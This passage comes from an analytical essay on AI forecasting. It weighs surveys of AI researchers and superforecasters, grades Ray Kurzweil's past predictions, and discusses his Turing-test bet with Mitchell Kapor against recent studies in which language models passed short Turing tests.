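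Researchers are more evenly divided on Good's intelligence explosion. In 2016, AI Impacts asked them about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chance about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Six years later, 54% put the chance at about even or better, up from 50%. Most of these researchers accept that machines will eventually go far beyond people, but they disagree about whether it would happen suddenly.

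Both results are older than the systems that now do a large share of AI companies' programming. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 26% of researchers said that AI capable of improving itself already exists, and another 21% expected it within two years. This question is easier to agree with because it describes a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue with little human help, and doesn't specify how fast this would happen. Only 6% of the same researchers thought superintelligence had arrived. METR (2025) has worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on more precise questions about how much progress would speed up if AI passed particular tests of research ability, but their pilot had only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters.

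None of the surveys described here included a question on whether machine intelligence will direct natural processes on a large scale. The closest question is about AI's overall effect on society by 2040. The institute's panelists answer it on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. In spring 2026, experts gave these levels average chances of 35%, 24% and 11%, and superforecasters gave almost the same figures. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

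An 11% chance that AI will matter as much as the appearance of our species is remarkable for a date so close. But it is a judgement about importance and doesn't imply control of the planet. Agriculture changed most of the Earth's habitable land over thousands of years, but a technology could also reach level 10 by transforming politics and work without changing the climate or the oceans. The surveyed experts therefore neither supported nor opposed Kurzweil's sixth epoch or Lovelock's cyborgs.

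### How much weight the answers deserve

Nine out of ten people invited to take the 2024 survey did not reply. Suppose those who did gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2042, and the rest would have given it 30%. The average for everyone invited would then be 32%. With a response rate this low, the result is representative only if the people who didn't reply have views much like those of the people who did.

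Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the respondents are probably representative of AI researchers. Her team hid the topic in the invitation, paid respondents and sent many reminders. In 2023 it also looked up details of people who hadn't replied, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. The response rate of 15% was about normal for such a large survey, she says, and another survey of AI researchers got only 4%.

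Hiding the topic is her best defence, because people can't decline a survey over a topic they don't know about. The comparison of groups is weaker evidence, since two professors of the same age and country can hold opposite views about AI. Hiding the topic may also get harder with each survey. The first became one of the most discussed papers of 2017, and researchers who have heard of the series may recognise the invitation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues instead that the series' framing pushed respondents towards alarm. That criticism concerns the questions about extinction, and affects the dates only if alarmed researchers also expect HLMI sooner.

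Survey results also depend on who is invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. In the 2018 conference survey, attendees of a meeting about human-level AI expected it sooner than attendees of the two general conferences did, the same pattern as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The AI Impacts samples may lean the other way. The team draws names from conferences where the leading companies now publish less, so it thinks their staff are probably under-represented.

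Those staff know things that others don't. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that the heads of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of systems but leave their definitions unclear. Wladawsky-Berger reports that these company heads predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, far earlier than the institute's panel does. They also need investors to believe them. Academics have incentives too, though smaller ones. In the Cybernews poll, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental discovery. They may well be right, but academics have some incentive to think so, because their work is to make discoveries.

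It is also unclear what evidence respondents based their dates on. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, and cognitive science came first (48%), ahead of neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%). These answers had no relevant correlation with the dates people gave. If respondents had based their dates on how they expected engineers to build HLMI, we would expect those who thought it needed only faster computers to give different dates from those who thought it needed a theory of the mind. About 18% ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 4% said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. At least some respondents seem to have given a general impression of the field's prospects, which would also explain how the release of a few impressive products could move the average date by 13 years.

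Knowing how AI systems work is a different skill from predicting when they will reach a given level. A specialist can often say what a current model fails at and why, but to give a date for HLMI she must also judge how much investors will spend, how many chips factories will make, and how fast machines will improve at jobs she has never done. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because the predictions can't be checked until it arrives. Superforecasters have a track record on other questions, but 80,000 Hours points out that it comes from predicting events a few months or years away, and that they may do no better than others on something without precedent.

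On the institute's panel, the two groups' forecasts came within three years of each other, despite the groups' different strengths. This agreement would be more reassuring if they had reached it independently. Both groups were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and that shared target would draw their dates together even if they disagreed about the machines themselves.

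## How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes. But futurists and experts have made many shorter-term forecasts about computers, games and conversation, and enough of those have reached their predicted dates to be judged by the same standard.

### Kurzweil's score

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* gives Kurzweil's predictions for life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded them himself. He marked 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, and Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that other people often repeat this figure.

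By "essentially correct" Kurzweil meant that a prediction was likely to come true within another year or two. He thought these should count because he had made his predictions for whole decades, and because his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. He similarly defended his forecast that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest was still nearly eight times slower, and IBM planned to start up a machine of that speed in 2012. When computing speed grows exponentially, a forecast that is only a few years early can still overstate the speed by a large factor. Kurzweil considered the forecast nearly right because the delay was short, while a critic who looked at the speed called it laughably wrong.

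To get independent grades for Ray Kurzweil's predictions, Stuart Armstrong split those for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle, as *Assessing Kurzweil* describes. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, graded them separately. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who gave more than 3,000 grades in total. The results for 2019 come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* and add up to 101% because of rounding.

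| | Kurzweil on 2009 | Nine volunteers on 2009 | Youtopia on 2009 | 34 volunteers on 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or mostly true | 86% | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Partly true or undecided | 12% | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| False or mostly false | 2% | 46% | 57% | 67% |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30% was much better than chance, but nobody has worked out what chance would be for predictions like these. A better comparison would be with other people's predictions from 1999, graded the same way.

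The percentages also depend on how the predictions are counted. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list splits this into two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. That makes Kurzweil half right, although the only daring part of the prediction had failed. Many statements are also related, so one mistake about virtual reality can produce several false grades.

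### A hit, a miss and an argument

In a book he wrote in the mid-1980s, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The prediction was clearly correct, because both the event and the deadline were specific.

He also predicted that by 2019 an "all-enveloping tactile environment", a virtual world that people could feel all over their bodies, would be widely available and fully convincing. Every volunteer who graded this prediction marked it false. The volunteers agreed completely on only five of the 105 statements, all of which they marked false and all of which were about virtual presence or touch.

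Kurzweil's prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009 is harder to grade. He marked it correct, citing phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to blouses and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Someone who takes "embedded" literally would mark it false, because these devices weren't built into the clothing.

The loose reading makes the prediction correct but much less impressive, because people were already carrying mobile phones in their pockets when Kurzweil wrote it. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* makes this objection to a similar claim of his, that computers would disappear by 2010. If having smartphones and pocket organisers means that computers have disappeared, then they had already disappeared when he spoke in 2005.

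The strictness of grading alone can greatly change a forecaster's measured accuracy. One grader put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10% to 20%, where a more lenient one had found over 50%, mainly because the stricter grader required every part of a prediction to be right.

### Software ahead of everything else

A reader's comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggests that Kurzweil overestimated change in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps were in ordinary use by about 2019, and the commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extrapolating trends in the methods of the time. But chips were still made of silicon then, not the carbon nanotubes Kurzweil expected, and the medical nanobots he predicted for the 2020s have not appeared.

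This is only an impression, and another reader who looked for clusters in the grades for 2019 found no dominant pattern. But the clearest failures all needed new physical equipment that people would wear, enter or swallow. His successes in software mostly ran on devices that people were buying anyway.

Even in computing, Kurzweil was too optimistic about how much computation a given sum would buy, the quantity that matters most to his argument. He predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 in that year's money would perform 20 million billion calculations a second. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple computer that cost more than $10,000 and managed 11 trillion. It calls the shortfall about a thousandfold, though the ratio is closer to 1,800. The comparison is a little harsh, because graphics cards offered far more computation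 for the money. At the price of the Nvidia card released in 2020, $6,000 bought about 240 trillion calculations a second, roughly one-eightieth of what he predicted.

### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, and goes to a charity named by the winner. Turing never specified how long the conversation should last or how expert the judges should be, so the two men had to write their own rules. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets them out:

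- Each man or his representative sits on a committee with a third, neutral member. They choose three judges and three people to compete with the computer.
- Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial.
- At least two judges must decide that the computer is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three people.

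Under the ranking rule, even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would finish in the top two of four only half the time, or slightly more often because ties count in its favour. Each session has at least three trials, and the published rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

The bet was still open in September 2025, when forecasters answering the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Neither man appears to have conceded since.

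By then, a machine had passed an easier version of the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then picked the human. Judges judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, but only 36% of the time without that character.

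The bet allows any software and lets candidates invent a life story, so playing a character wouldn't disqualify the program. But judges had five minutes to split between two conversations, or about two and a half minutes for each, which is roughly a fiftieth of the time the bet allows. The judges were students and paid online participants, and many were easy to fool. Nearly a quarter of them took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human. Kapor's side will presumably want judges who know the mistakes language models tend to make.

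*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version of the research. It added a 15-minute test in which GPT-5 passed as the human 59% of the time, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). Meta's Llama model scored 56% in both the five-minute and 15-minute tests, so the extra ten minutes did not seem to help judges much. If each of three judges had a 59% chance of being fooled, at least two of them would be fooled 63% of the time. Those odds would favor Kurzweil, but nobody knows whether they would hold over two hours with an expert.

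Passing this test is also an odd measure of intelligence. Judges took spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a real person, so a machine that far surpassed people could fail unless it hid much of its ability. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness". Passing it doesn't show that a machine can do most jobs.

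Kurzweil has rejected at least one apparent success for his forecasts. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by posing as a 13-year-old boy. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

Kurzweil is more lenient about the deadline. In a film he made, a computer character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win their bet, but argues that his own vision would still be "essentially correct". That is fair if the dispute is about whether machines can ever pass the test, but it doesn't help anyone using his record to decide how far to trust his date of 2045.

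### Older dates

Several pioneers whose ideas Kurzweil developed also gave dates for their predictions. The table also includes two forecasts by the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, quoted in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026).

| Who, and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer becomes world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years late |
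| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do within twenty years | They could not in 1985, and still can't |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, before 2001 | Nobody built one |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human equivalence within forty years | Open until 2028 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, probably not before 2005 or after 2030 | Right about 2005, and open until 2030 |

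Good claimed only that his machine was more likely than not to be built, so one miss does little to discredit him. Simon did not hedge his forecast. Vinge's was the most careful, since he gave a range of dates and an arrival before that range would have proved him wrong.

Moravec's record shows the same gap between hardware and results as Kurzweil's. The archive also quotes him as expecting computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010, which didn't happen. Hardware that could match his estimate of the brain's speed, about 10¹⁴ operations a second, cost roughly $2,500 by 2020, eight years before the end of his forty-year forecast. But nobody had a program that could use it to do everything a person can.

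The archive's anonymous compilers collect failed predictions, so their list can't show how often forecasters are right. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala tried to avoid this problem by analysing 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from experts and amateurs. Most commonly, forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. The experts disagreed widely, and as a group their dates were much like those of amateurs and of earlier forecasters who had already turned out to be wrong.

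A forecast of about twenty years is convenient because it is near enough to interest people but too far off for anyone to check soon. Some current forecasts fall in this range. In December 2024, AI researchers put HLMI 18 years away, and in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI 24 years away. But the researchers' expected wait fell by more than half over eight years of surveys, so they were probably responding to something they had seen rather than repeating a habitual figure.

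The field's founders were also too optimistic. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field. Its organisers hoped that a small group could make significant progress on problems such as language and abstract thought in one summer. They knew more about computers than almost anyone, but nobody had yet tried most of the work they had planned.

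### The experts' record

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. In the first survey, researchers estimated when machines would be able to do specific tasks. They expected machines to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, and language models could do it by 2023. They thought machines would need more than forty years to produce mathematics worthy of the top journals, including choosing which theorems to prove. Ten years later, AI systems were proving results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, though people had still chosen many of the problems.

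The forecasters were too optimistic about other tasks. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none could. They were nearly right about poker. They expected machines to master it by about 2020, and a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at the six-player game in 2019.

The researchers' mistakes look somewhat like Kurzweil's, since both expected machines to become good at handling physical objects sooner than they did. But the researchers also expected progress in language and mathematics to come later than it did, while Kurzweil's language forecasts were comparatively accurate.

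Professional forecasters haven't done better. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. In July 2025, two AI companies announced that their systems had reached it. This result alone would prove little, because unlikely events sometimes happen, but both groups had also given low odds to the scores that AI reached on several other tests. In 2026 the institute reported that, judging by recent benchmark results, the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

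The AI Impacts date for HLMI also came earlier in each of the three surveys after 2016. If forecasters use everything they know, their next revision should be as likely to be later as earlier. Three earlier dates in a row would then happen by chance one time in eight, and the first move was only a year. This weakly suggests that the older dates were too late, but the new dates could also be an overreaction to a few impressive products.

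The experts underestimated AI's progress on the tests, but the HLMI date shouldn't be corrected by the same amount, because benchmarks mostly cover work that a computer can mark, where AI has advanced fastest. HLMI depends on the slowest task, which may well be physical, and researchers have sometimes been too optimistic about physical tasks. Their record is a good reason to expect machines to pass more written tests sooner than the median expert does, but a weaker reason to expect them to replace workers such as plumbers sooner.

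### Being right for the wrong reason

A forecaster's good record is most useful for judging predictions similar to the ones he got right. Kurzweil has done best at predicting what ordinary computers and software would do within ten or twenty years, which gives some support to his claim that machines will match people in conversation by 2029. His 2045 singularity also requires devices that connect brains to computers, so it is closer to his physical and biological predictions, on which he has done badly. None of his graded predictions tested whether an intelligence would greatly exceed ours or spread through the universe. Even a perfect record of predicting computer prices since 1999 would not be evidence about what goals such an intelligence would have or whether it could travel between galaxies.

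He also seems to do worse over longer periods. Some readers of the 2019 grades wondered whether he predicts the right events but puts them too early. If he is always ten years early, his 2029 forecast will come true in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, a forecast made in 1999 for 2029 will come true in 2059. One commenter sympathetic to this defence gave the ten-year delay a 15% chance of being right and the doubling a 25% chance.

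A prediction can also come true for reasons unrelated to the argument behind it. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely by 2019, but neither did. A few months later, both predictions seemed to have come true because the pandemic had closed offices and schools. If the virus had spread a year earlier, Armstrong's volunteers might have marked both correct, although Kurzweil's reasoning about technology would have been no better.

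The same could happen with the bet. If a computer passes in 2029, it will almost certainly be a language model trained on text, whereas Kurzweil, as AI Impacts notes, based his date on brain scanning. He would deserve credit for the date, but he would not have shown that engineers can read a brain in detail, which the merger he predicts for 2045 requires.
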